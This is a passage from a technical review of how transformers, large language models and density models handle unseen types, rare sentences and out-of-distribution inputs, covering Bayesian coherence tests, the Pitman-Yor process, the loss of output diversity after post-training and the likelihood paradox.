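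Feder and Urbanke scored the forecast of what comes after a new token, but not the probability that a new token would appear.

Placing probability well also required enough capacity. In another family, each of 16 labels stood for a pair of hidden coordinates that changed independently, and the assignment of labels to pairs differed between sequences. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers had losses 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token higher than a predictor that knew the source exactly. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the hidden pairs did slightly better, with an excess loss of 0.124 bits. Eight-layer transformers with more training had an excess loss of 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 of full Bayesian inference.

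### Sources outside the training family

Exact Bayesian inference is optimal only if the prior is right. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on coins whose probability of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, then tested it on a coin with probability 0.4. A Bayesian with the same prior becomes certain that the probability is 0.2 and keeps losing 0.151 bits per toss relative to the correct forecast, no matter how many tosses it sees. After 256 tosses, the transformer was losing 0.130 bits per toss, while one trained on coins with every possible bias was losing only 0.003.

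In the larger experiment, each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of coordinates, and the table matching tokens to pairs was the same in every training sequence. Each coordinate followed its own rules, independently of the other. Feder and Urbanke then scrambled the table for the test sequences. These were as predictable as before to anyone who knew the new table, but the coordinates as the network had learnt to read them were no longer independent.

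They calculated in advance that the Bayesian predictor would still have an excess loss of 2.237 bits per token after unlimited data. After 1,024 tokens, its excess loss was 2.299 bits, and a two-layer transformer's was 2.309. Two four-layer transformers did not do meaningfully better, at 2.300 and 2.305. With the original table, the two-layer transformer's excess loss was only 0.066 bits.

A uniform guess has a loss of 6 bits per token here, and a predictor that knew the source exactly would have a loss of 3.1. With unlimited data, the misled Bayesian predictor's loss would fall only to 5.3 bits, about a quarter of the possible improvement. It can't do better because its prior assigns zero probability to sources in which the coordinates interact, and evidence can't raise a probability of zero.

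Reserving a little probability for a broader family would have helped in the long run. If a Bayesian mixes in a general model of 64 tokens with a prior probability of one in a thousand, its total loss over any sequence is at most 10 bits more than the general model's. The loss under the wrong assumption is more than 2 bits per token, so it reaches 10 bits in about five tokens. The general model would still need a long sequence to learn its 64 rows. But because it makes definite predictions, it is a usable version of the scientist's "none of the above" hypothesis.

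In a third test, Feder and Urbanke changed the source after 256 tokens by replacing the rules for one or both coordinates, without resetting the predictors. With both replaced, the transformer's excess loss was still 0.416 bits at 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.417 for the Bayesian predictor and 0.066 for the transformer when nothing changed. A Bayesian predictor that assumes a fixed source treats the outdated observations as relevant, so the new ones take a long time to outweigh them. The transformers were trained only on fixed sources and adapted just as slowly.

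Predictions matched Bayes less closely in some of these tests than on familiar sources. When a coin's bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the loss of the transformer trained on those two biases differed from the Bayesian loss by up to 0.17 bits. Training doesn't reward agreement with Bayes on sequences it never produces, so agreement there has to be checked case by case.

Feder and Urbanke suggest that wrong assumptions would likewise keep hurting a language model's predictions on unfamiliar text, however long the prompt. They did not test this, and they expect the comparison with Bayes to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources. Internet text may well not be drawn this way.

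### Do large pretrained models forecast coherently?

Nobody can write down the prior of a model trained on internet text, so there is no exact forecast to compare its forecasts with. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead tested the martingale property, a condition that every Bayesian predictor must meet when the data are exchangeable. If a model generates the next few observations itself and then forecasts the one after, that forecast, averaged over many attempts, should be the same as it was before, because the generated observations contain no new information.

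The Pitman-Yor process has this property for any particular type. In the walker's log of ten birds, with d = 0.4 and θ = 0, the robin's probability is 0.36. It rises to 4.6/11, or 0.418, if the next bird is another robin, and falls to 3.6/11, or 0.327, if it is anything else. The average of these two values, weighted by 0.36 and 0.64, is again 0.36.

The probability of a new type, by contrast, falls on average from one observation to the next, because a type stops being new once it has appeared. In the same log, it is 0.200 for the next bird and averages 0.189 for the one after. A coherence test for novelty would therefore have to check that the probability falls by the right amount.

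Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old, on data without new types. In one experiment, the models saw 50 tosses of a biased coin. When they then generated 25 more, most results fell within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, more of the forecasts drifted. Every model tested on numbers drawn from a bell curve, except GPT-3.5, clearly failed in the main setting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short statements about patients' symptoms and diseases.

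A second check measured how quickly each model's uncertainty shrank as it saw more data. Uncertainty shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues think that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests after its initial training, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coins.

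Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way. A milder reading is that the models approximate Bayesian learning but make occasional errors, which accumulate. A 1 per cent chance of an error at each step gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one error over 100 steps. To allow for this, Falck and colleagues concentrated on short continuations and used checks that tolerate outliers. Failures on short continuations are therefore stronger evidence against Bayesian learning than failures on long ones.

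Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same problem in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer a question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift, and so did further training that penalised drift. Kim and colleagues point out that settled averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. The failure therefore looks temporary for this kind of question, but answering one question repeatedly is easier than learning an unknown distribution from data, and no new type can appear when the options are fixed.

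### Recovering a network's prior, and the missing Pitman-Yor test

A network can match the Bayesian forecast for the next observation and still represent the source incorrectly. Someone certain that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5. So does someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. But the first person gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.25, while the second gives it 0.5.

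Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use longer continuations to tell such cases apart in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* They trained a transformer on tosses of coins with every possible bias, gave it 32 tosses, five of them heads, and had it generate many long continuations. The share of heads in each completed sequence is one draw from the network's implied posterior for the bias. These draws closely matched the exact posterior, and draws made from an empty prompt closely matched the uniform prior.

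The method also applies to networks trained on a limited set of sources. For these networks, exact Bayesian inference gives zero probability to every source outside the set. Earlier experiments had shown that transformers follow this rule when the set is small but behave as if any source were possible when it is large, even though this slightly raises their training loss. At intermediate sizes, a network may first allow for new sources and then stop doing so with more training. Aswadi and colleagues found both patterns in the recovered beliefs. A network that fits its training distribution more exactly can therefore be worse prepared for a new source.

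None of these experiments, from Snell and colleagues' to Aswadi and colleagues', uses sequences drawn from a Pitman-Yor process. Most use a closed alphabet, in which the number of unseen types can only shrink. Snell and colleagues' numbered labels come closest to an open list, but in their Dirichlet sequences, having seen many types doesn't make another new type more likely. That dependence is the main feature of the Pitman-Yor rule, so the evidence that small networks learn the right forecast doesn't yet cover it.

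Their design could test this with little change. One could train the network on labels from a Pitman-Yor process with d = 0.5 and θ = 1, then record the probability it assigns to a new type before showing the next item. After 100 observations, the correct probability is 0.06 if 10 types have appeared and 0.16 if 30 have. A network that had learnt only a Dirichlet rule would assign the same probability in both cases. Aswadi and colleagues' method suggests a further check on long continuations, where doubling the length should multiply the number of types by about 1.41.

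Even a good result would come from models much smaller than today's large ones. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers with at most 26 million parameters, and D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers with two layers. The training sequences also came from sources simple enough to specify completely, which allowed exact comparison with the correct forecast but left out most of what makes natural data hard to predict.

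## Language models on sentences and continuations they have not seen

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so tests on ordinary text can't compare a model's probabilities with the correct ones. Researchers can instead replace English with sentences generated by another language model, because they can calculate each sentence's exact probability. They can also hold back part of a real text and measure how much probability a model gives to continuations that occur only there.

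### New words from old tokens

A language model picks each token from a fixed list, and a large training set contains nearly all of them, so a single token is almost never new. The model can still produce new words because many tokens are fragments of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the list, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together. Common words become single tokens, and rare ones stay in pieces. The single characters or bytes remain on the list, so a model can spell any word.

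LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, sampled sentences from a network with this kind of vocabulary. The sentences included new combinations of known parts, such as the word "gothicrevolution" and "mostrughenai", the name of some mountains.

Counting different tokens instead of different words can miss much of the new vocabulary in a text. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, measured vocabulary growth in six long literary and philosophical works, each in five languages. In Russian, the number of different words grew as the 0.92 power of the text's length, but the number of different tokens grew only as the 0.81 power. In English, the two exponents were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. New tokens also ran out sooner than new words, because a tokenizer has a finite list of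 tokens.

Most of the novelty in text is in its sequences of tokens. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, trained small models on about 50 million tokens of text, with a vocabulary of 8,192. In held-out text, 31 per cent of tokens had never followed the preceding two tokens in training, and 66 per cent had never followed the preceding three. Hardly any long sentence occurs twice, so a model is about right to give nearly all its probability to unseen sentences, but it is harder to divide that probability correctly among them.

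### A language whose probabilities are known

LeBrun and colleagues studied this with an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated its output as the language to be learnt. In this language, "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about one in 36 million, and a remark about fisheries in a global financial crisis about one in a billion billion.

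The learners were GPT-2 models of several sizes and an LSTM, an older recurrent design. In the first experiment, each learnt from a million sentences and then assigned probabilities to 500,000 new ones. The error for a sentence was the log of the learner's probability minus the log of the true probability, so a negative error means the learner gave the sentence too little probability.

Both designs underestimated the probability of most fresh sentences, and the error grew as sentences got rarer. More passes over the same million training sentences did not fix this. By about the fifth pass, the medium GPT-2 gave both common and rare training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, but it still underestimated the probabilities of fresh ones.

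LeBrun and colleagues next trained three models on 30 million sentences, in 60 rounds of 500,000 new sentences each. The errors shrank at first and then levelled off. The pattern was the same when they started from a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary web text.

One possible explanation is that rare sentences tend to be long, so small errors on each token add up. LeBrun and colleagues checked this by multiplying the average error per token by sentence length. The actual errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate.

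The probability missing from these sentences had to be on other strings, and the learners had not overestimated common sentences. To find it, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. This produced 15 million strings, most of them ill-formed. The medium GPT-2 trained on 30 million sentences estimated the probability of lightly edited strings about right, but overestimated the probability of heavily edited strings and of strings of randomly chosen tokens.

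Rarity alone doesn't explain these overestimates. When an intact sentence and a scrambled string had the same low probability in the artificial language, the learner tended to underestimate the sentence's probability and overestimate the string's. The learners also did worse on versions of the language where the choice of each token was less random. LeBrun and colleagues concluded that such networks spread probability too evenly over possible sequences.

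### How much the underestimates prove

The average underestimate is not evidence of a bias against new sentences, because any imperfect learner would show one. Write L(x) for the true probability of sentence x and M(x) for the learner's. Averaged over sentences from the language, the error is

Σ L(x) [log M(x) − log L(x)] = −KL(L‖M) ≤ 0

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical.

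Suppose a language has only two sentences, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a learner gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The learner has doubled the probability of the rare sentence, yet its average error is negative, about −0.04.

This kind of test, which samples only from the true language, will also mostly miss strings whose probability the learner greatly overestimates. The ratio M(x)/L(x) averages at most 1 over sentences from the language, so on average no more than a tenth of the sampled sentences can have a probability ten or more times too high.

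The trend with rarity is better evidence, since the formula doesn't require errors to grow as sentences get rarer. In the two-sentence example, the learner overestimates the rare sentence. But rare sentences might look underestimated simply because the learner divides their probability unevenly. Suppose two rare sentences each have a probability of 0.01, and a learner gives them 0.018 and 0.002. Their total is right, but the average error is −0.51, the same as if the learner had cut both probabilities by 40 per cent.

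The scrambled strings help decide between these explanations. The learner gave too much probability to implausible new strings and too little to most plausible new sentences, like the model in the first section that reserved enough probability for new birds but gave most of it to penguins. The results for training sentences also suggest that the learner misplaced the probability for new strings. If every seen sentence has the right probability, the total left for unseen strings must also be right, because all the probabilities sum to one.

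LeBrun and colleagues compared individual strings, so their experiment doesn't show how much probability went to nonsense in total. Scrambled strings are so numerous that a tiny excess on each could add up to a large amount. The learners were also small by current standards, but the artificial language came from a network of the same kind as most of them, which should have made it easier to learn than English.

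### Repeated passes over the same text

The study by Yu and colleagues began with AI agents trying to improve a small language model. One of their changes was to add an n-gram memory, a table of learned vectors for pairs and triples of tokens. The model looks up the latest pair and triple and uses their vectors to help predict the next token. This worked well until the training program reached the end of its text and started again. The loss on training text then dropped sharply, while the loss on held-out text stalled or rose.

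Yu and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simpler transformer, with and without the memory. For a sample of three-token contexts, they added up the probability that each model gave to continuations it had seen after each context in training. Between one pass and four, this total rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with the memory and from 0.22 to 0.41 without it.

Their counts also give a rough estimate of what the total should have been. About 69 per cent of positions in the held-out text had a three-token context that occurred in training, and in 34 per cent of all positions the continuation had also followed that context in training. Familiar contexts therefore had a new continuation about half the time.

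| Probability given to continuations new to the context | After one pass | After four passes | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| With n-gram memory | 0.57 | 0.31 | about 0.50 |
| Plain transformer | 0.78 | 0.59 | about 0.50 |

The model with the memory started close to the right value and fell well below it. The plain model started too high and moved towards the right value.

Placement also improved in the plain model. The probability it gave to continuations that followed the context only in the held-out text rose from 0.013 to 0.06, or from under 2 per cent to about 10 per cent of the total probability it gave to new continuations. That share can't be expected to reach 100 per cent, because a sample of held-out text contains only some of the plausible continuations.

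The losses show the same contrast on new continuations of familiar two-token contexts. The plain model's loss fell from 6.9 to 5.6 nats over the first three passes, while the memory model's rose from 7.5 to 9.0. A uniform guess among 8,192 tokens also has a loss of 9.0, so the memory model had become, on average, no better than chance on these continuations.

It had also become overconfident. Near the end of the third pass, its own probabilities implied an average loss of 2.93 nats, but its actual loss on held-out text was 5.26. For the plain model, the two figures were 3.59 and 3.58.

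Yu and colleagues explain the difference by how much training on one context changes predictions in others. In their training text, "petting your" was followed by "dog" once and never by "cat". Each pass over this phrase pushes the probability of "dog" up and that of every other continuation down. In a plain transformer, text about other pets also affects the prediction, so the probability of "cat" can rise too. An n-gram memory gives "petting your" its own vector, which makes it easier to fit that context separately. Between the first and fifth passes, the model with the memory raised the probability of "dog" and lowered that of "cat", while the plain model raised both.

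A test of this explanation excluded a random 2 per cent of three-token contexts from the training loss during the second pass. The gap between held-out and training loss for these contexts grew by only 0.007 nats, compared with 1.018 nats when they were included. For a comparison group of other contexts, the gap grew by about 1.0 nats in both runs. Repeating a context's own examples therefore caused almost all of the growth in its gap.

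Results were worst for rare contexts. For two-token contexts that occurred once in training, 79 per cent of held-out continuations were new. As the number of occurrences rose from 1 to 1,000, this share fell roughly as the −0.23 power of the count, so a tenfold increase cut it by about 40 per cent. The memory model's gap fell with nearly the same exponent, −0.25. For three-token contexts the two exponents differed much more, at −0.21 for the share and −0.47 for the gap.

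In a Pitman-Yor process with discount d, the probability of a new type falls as n^(d − 1), so an exponent of 0.23 corresponds to a discount of about 0.77. The comparison is rough because the measurements pool contexts that differ widely in how varied their continuations are.

A version of the Good-Turing estimate came fairly close to the measured shares using training counts alone. For contexts seen once, the estimate is the share of twice-seen contexts whose two continuations differed, which was 70 per cent, compared with the measured 79. Over the whole range of counts, the estimates were 6 to 14 per cent too low. Yu and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they split the training text in two, so differences between the training and held-out documents can't be the only cause. The method assumes independent draws, which natural text doesn't provide.

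Switching off the memory for contexts seen eight times or fewer reduced the loss on held-out text from 5.30 to 4.12 nats after about three passes, but the plain model still did better, at about 3.6. Too much repetition also hurt the plain model, whose held-out loss was lowest after seven passes and then slowly rose.

Yu and colleagues got these results from small models, with settings they chose to make the effect large. In a version that stored only triples, enlarging the training text to nearly a billion tokens reduced the gap after three passes to 0.22 nats. Initial training of large models usually uses most of the text only once, so Yu and colleagues expect the problem to matter more in later training, which often repeats small datasets. They have not tested whether it occurs in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with public weights and an n-gram memory of 196 billion parameters.

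### Vocabulary growth in generated text

Generated text is easier to collect than probabilities, but it depends on the sampler as well as the model. Most samplers have a temperature setting, T, and raise each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T before rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose a model gives one common word a probability of 0.5 and each of 500 rare words a probability of 0.001. Rare words make up half of all samples at T = 1 but only 0.2 per cent at T = 0.5. Some samplers also discard the least probable tokens.

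A lack of rare words in generated text is weak evidence that the model underestimates their probability, because the sampling settings may have suppressed them. Counting new types in a model's samples gives a valid estimate of its new-type probability only if the samples are drawn from the full distribution at a temperature of 1.

Realistic vocabulary growth doesn't prove that a model's probabilities are good either. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii generated a million words from each of several older models trained on wikitext-2. Vocabulary grows with an exponent of 0.75 in wikitext-2, 0.78 in text from the hierarchical Pitman-Yor model, and 0.76 to 0.78 in text from six recurrent networks. Yet perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, was 187 for the hierarchical Pitman-Yor model and 50 for the best network.

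The models differed more in how they clustered words. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii used a measure that is 0.5 when words are drawn independently and higher when they come in bursts. The measure was 0.62 for the original text, 0.50 for the hierarchical Pitman-Yor model and 0.52 to 0.59 for the networks.

Mikhaylovskiy generated texts of at least 24,000 tokens each from 11 more recent models at a range of temperatures. At low temperatures the text soon became repetitive and new tokens stopped appearing. Most of the base models came closest to human vocabulary growth at a temperature near 1, though the larger Llama models needed about 2. Versions trained to follow instructions usually needed higher temperatures than the base models, especially in the Qwen family. Mikhaylovskiy attributes this to instruction training, which narrows the models' probability distributions. At high temperatures, smaller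 models could produce gibberish with much the same vocabulary growth curve as human writing.

The results of comparisons with human writers depend on what the researchers count. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, found vocabulary growth exponents of 0.522 for answers from GPT-3.5 and 0.539 for answers from people. If both started with the same size of vocabulary, the people would have used only about 12 per cent more distinct words after the text had grown a thousandfold.

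Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, found a much larger difference. Eight million tokens of generated text contained 46,260 different words, compared with 122,758 in the same amount of human text. In the generated text, 69 per cent of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 89 per cent in the human text. Part of this difference may come from the choice of texts, because the generated text came from a limited set of prompts and the human text may have covered more subjects.

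Asking a model to rewrite existing documents gives better control over the subject. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) did this for eight of its nine datasets. It found less diversity among rare words in the generated text than in the human text in all nine. In eight of the nine, the model spread its use of common words more evenly than people did.

### How post-training narrows output

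After learning to predict text, most models go through post-training, which teaches them to give useful answers and also changes the probabilities they assign. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured this change with a branching factor, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes as the effective number of plausible next steps. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a uniform choice among 12 tokens has a branching factor of 12.

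Post-training typically reduced the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its previous value. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 0.955 and 0.045 has a branching factor of 1.2. When one token has this much of the probability, changing the sampler makes little difference.

Entropy doesn't show whether the lost options were good. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked at this more closely in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, with the same sampler for every model, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

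The Think and Instruct versions both went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on rewards for their own answers. A third version, RL-Zero, had only reinforcement learning.

| Version | Change after example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
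| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the original model's diversity. The Think version lost most of its diversity while learning from 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and recovered some diversity by training on examples from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity depends on the training data as well as the training method.

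Word counts would not have shown this loss, because the Think version had learnt to tell similar stories in different words. In creative writing, its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On a set of school maths problems, the original model was right in 56 per cent of attempts and the Think version in 93 per cent, so its answers were bound to become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by comparing only the correct answers. Among these, 83 per cent of the loss in variety remained on a test of following instructions, and 38 per cent remained on a programming test.

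Every model used the same sampler, so the differences between them come from their probabilities. The sizes of those differences still depend on the sampler, which discarded the least likely tokens and ran at a temperature of 0.6, rather than the 1.0 recommended for the original model. Post-training that rewards good answers doesn't train a model to match how often people write each possible answer, so a low probability for an unusual answer isn't necessarily a forecasting error.

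### When generated text becomes training data

A sampler's lack of variety does become a forecasting error if the next model learns from its output. Rare types can disappear even when the sampler uses the model's exact probabilities. If a model only copies the frequencies in its training data and generates a dataset of the same size for its successor, a type that occurs once in the first dataset has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the second. A type that disappears can't return, so if every later model does the same, the chance that it has gone rises to 53 per cent after two generations and 84 per cent after ten. A temperature below 1 makes rare types disappear faster.

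Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that the tails of the distribution progressively disappear when models train on recursively generated data.

If a Pitman-Yor process replaced the copying model, it would keep producing new types, so the number of types need not collapse. But it would draw replacements from the base distribution, which contains no information about which types were lost. If owls disappeared from the data, penguins could take their place. The total probability of new types could stay realistic while less and less of it went to real types. Adding original data in every generation allows lost types to reappear.

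Bentley and colleagues have so far found no sign of shrinking vocabulary in millions of scientific abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, where the use of language models rose sharply from 2023. Vocabulary grew slightly faster after 2023 than expected from earlier trends. These abstracts are a weak test of whether language models reduce vocabulary, because people choose the subjects and edit the text, and new research brings new terms.

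## Deciding whether an input belongs to a new class

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs divides all its probability between those two labels, so it assigns zero probability to a new class even when the picture shows an aeroplane. Detectors therefore compute a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which should be lower for unfamiliar inputs. They classify an input as new if its score falls below a chosen threshold.

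The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, report that confidence is still competitive with more elaborate scores on the main benchmarks. This score can work only if unfamiliar inputs lower the confidence, which they don't always do.

### Confidence far from the training data

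Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a common kind of network, confidence approaches 100 per cent far from the data in almost every direction. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They split the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the outputs are linear functions of the input. A point that keeps moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From there on, the output for each label changes at a constant rate, so the label with the highest rate eventually has the largest output, by a margin that keeps growing.

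Suppose the outputs for "cat" and "dog" start equal, and then "cat" rises by 0.3 per unit of distance and "dog" by 0.1. The confidence in "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the "cat" output minus the "dog" output. This confidence is 0.88 after 10 units and 0.99995 after 50. Dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only increases the distance at which the confidence reaches these values.

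Other designs avoid high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near the training examples, make all labels about equally probable far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class also prevents high confidence in the original classes in ReLU networks, because the extra class dominates them far from the data.

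The ReLU theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues trained image networks on equal numbers of real pictures and noise images, and taught them to give every label the same probability on the noise. A stronger version searched near each noise image for the image on which the network was most confident, and trained on that instead. It reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of images, and accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

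Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that ordinary networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs without any such training. They compared each network's predictions with the constant answer that would minimise the training loss if given for every input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data. They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a small model to distinguish it from the training set. Across eight datasets of images and text, the more easily the small model could do this, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant answer.

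Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the internal features that unfamiliar inputs produce. These features align less well with the learnt weights, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on constants stored in the network, whose combined effect is close to the best constant answer.

The two findings concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues scaled inputs up without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues used noisy, rotated or redrawn pictures whose pixel values stayed in the normal range. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. They can't yet predict when the drift will occur.

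In these tests, the correct label was still on the list, so no input belonged to a new class. Drifting towards a constant answer would not identify such an input, because the constant still divides all the probability among known labels. If 95 per cent of the training pictures showed cats, a network that reverted to the constant would label an unrecognisable picture "cat" with 95 per cent confidence.

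The drift toward a constant answer is useful if the network can abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards of 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as inputs became less familiar, whereas ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

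On harder tests, confidence thresholds accept most unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested confidence and three similar scores on 14 models trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of ImageNet pictures also accepted more than 60 per cent of pictures from other sources.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that flagging images to which a density model gives a low density can fail badly. This is the obvious rule to use with a density model, which seems better suited to the task than a classifier because it learns the distribution of the images and not just how to choose between labels.

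"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports tests of a model called Glow, which was trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 dataset and tested on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.46 for CIFAR-10 photographs the model had not seen and 2.39 for the house numbers. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so Glow gave the house numbers a higher density by an average of about 3,300 bits per picture. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of density model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density.

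Nalisnick and colleagues first looked for the cause of this likelihood paradox in Glow's design. Glow converts each picture into a code by reversible steps. The picture's density is the density of its code multiplied by a factor measuring how much the conversion stretches the space around the picture. For house numbers, the code's density was slightly lower, as it should be, but the stretching factor was much higher. Yet the paradox remained in a version of Glow where the stretching factor was the same for every picture.

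They analyzed that version and attributed the difference to the averages and variances of the pixels and to the curvature of the model's density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that models assign high likelihoods particularly to images "simpler" than the training images.

A bell curve in many dimensions shows why simpler pictures can have higher density. Suppose a picture is 3,072 independent draws from a standard bell curve. The density is highest for a blank picture, where every number equals the average of zero. Its log density is about 2,200 bits higher than that of a typical draw, although blank pictures practically never occur. Pictures that vary less than the training pictures can therefore have higher densities than any of them. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed a typicality test, which flags pictures whose density is either unusually high or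 unusually low.

A model can assign a high probability to each picture of a house number and still assign a tiny total probability to all of them, because such simple pictures are few compared with all possible photographs. The paradox therefore doesn't show that the model would often generate house numbers. A better check is to draw samples from the model and count how many show house numbers.

### Why a perfect density does not settle the question

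Better training would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out that density depends on the units used to record the data.

Suppose a measurement lies between 0 and 1, with 90 per cent of cases spread evenly over the lower half and 10 per cent over the upper half. The density is 1.8 in the lower half and 0.2 in the upper, so cases in the upper half look unusual. If we rescale the measurement so that the lower half stretches to cover 95 per cent of the range, the density there falls to about 0.95 and the density in the upper part rises to 2. The upper cases now look more typical than the lower ones, although they still make up only 10 per cent of the total.

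Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce any ranking of the points by density. With two or more dimensions, it can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an unusual one while leaving the overall distribution the same. The typicality test has the same weakness, because one choice of coordinates makes the density equal everywhere, so every point counts as typical.

Their example with real units is a picture in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but the density rule picks out a dark grey that looks much like black. The rule misses the white pixels because they are all nearly the same colour, while the black ones are spread over a thousand times as many colours, so both groups have the same density.

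Le Lan and Dinh mention concurrent work that attributes the failures of the simple rule, which flags low-density inputs as new, to errors in the trained models. If photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of the animal photographs would give house numbers a density of zero, and the rule would work. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that there is no overlap, because even slight random noise in the pixels makes every density positive. Using discrete types avoids the problem of units, but the probabilities then depend on how finely one divides the types, as in the bird log.

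Li and colleagues give an example in which a worse model of the familiar inputs is better at detecting new ones. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and new inputs follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although an input at 2 is much more likely to be new. Given one random input of each kind, the perfect model rates the new one as more unusual 86 per cent of the time. This percentage is the AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, and guessing gives 50 per cent. A badly wrong model centred far below zero reaches 92 per cent, the best possible here.

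The probability that an input belongs to a new class depends on the ratio of its density among new inputs to its density among familiar ones. This ratio doesn't depend on the units used to measure the input. But using it requires an explicit guess about what new inputs look like, and converting it into a probability also requires knowing how often they arrive.

### The Bayesian odds of a new class

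A Dirichlet process mixture makes both assumptions. It treats each class as a cluster of points, described for example by a bell curve with its own centre and spread, and lets new clusters appear according to the restaurant rule. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) uses such mixtures to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

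Suppose the training data contain N inputs in K classes, with N_k of them in class k. Before the next input arrives, a known class has weight N_k and a new class has weight α, which is Linderman and colleagues' symbol for the concentration θ. Once the input x is visible, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by how well that class predicts x:

odds of a known class = [N₁p(x | class 1) + … + N_K p(x | class K)] / [α p₀(x)]

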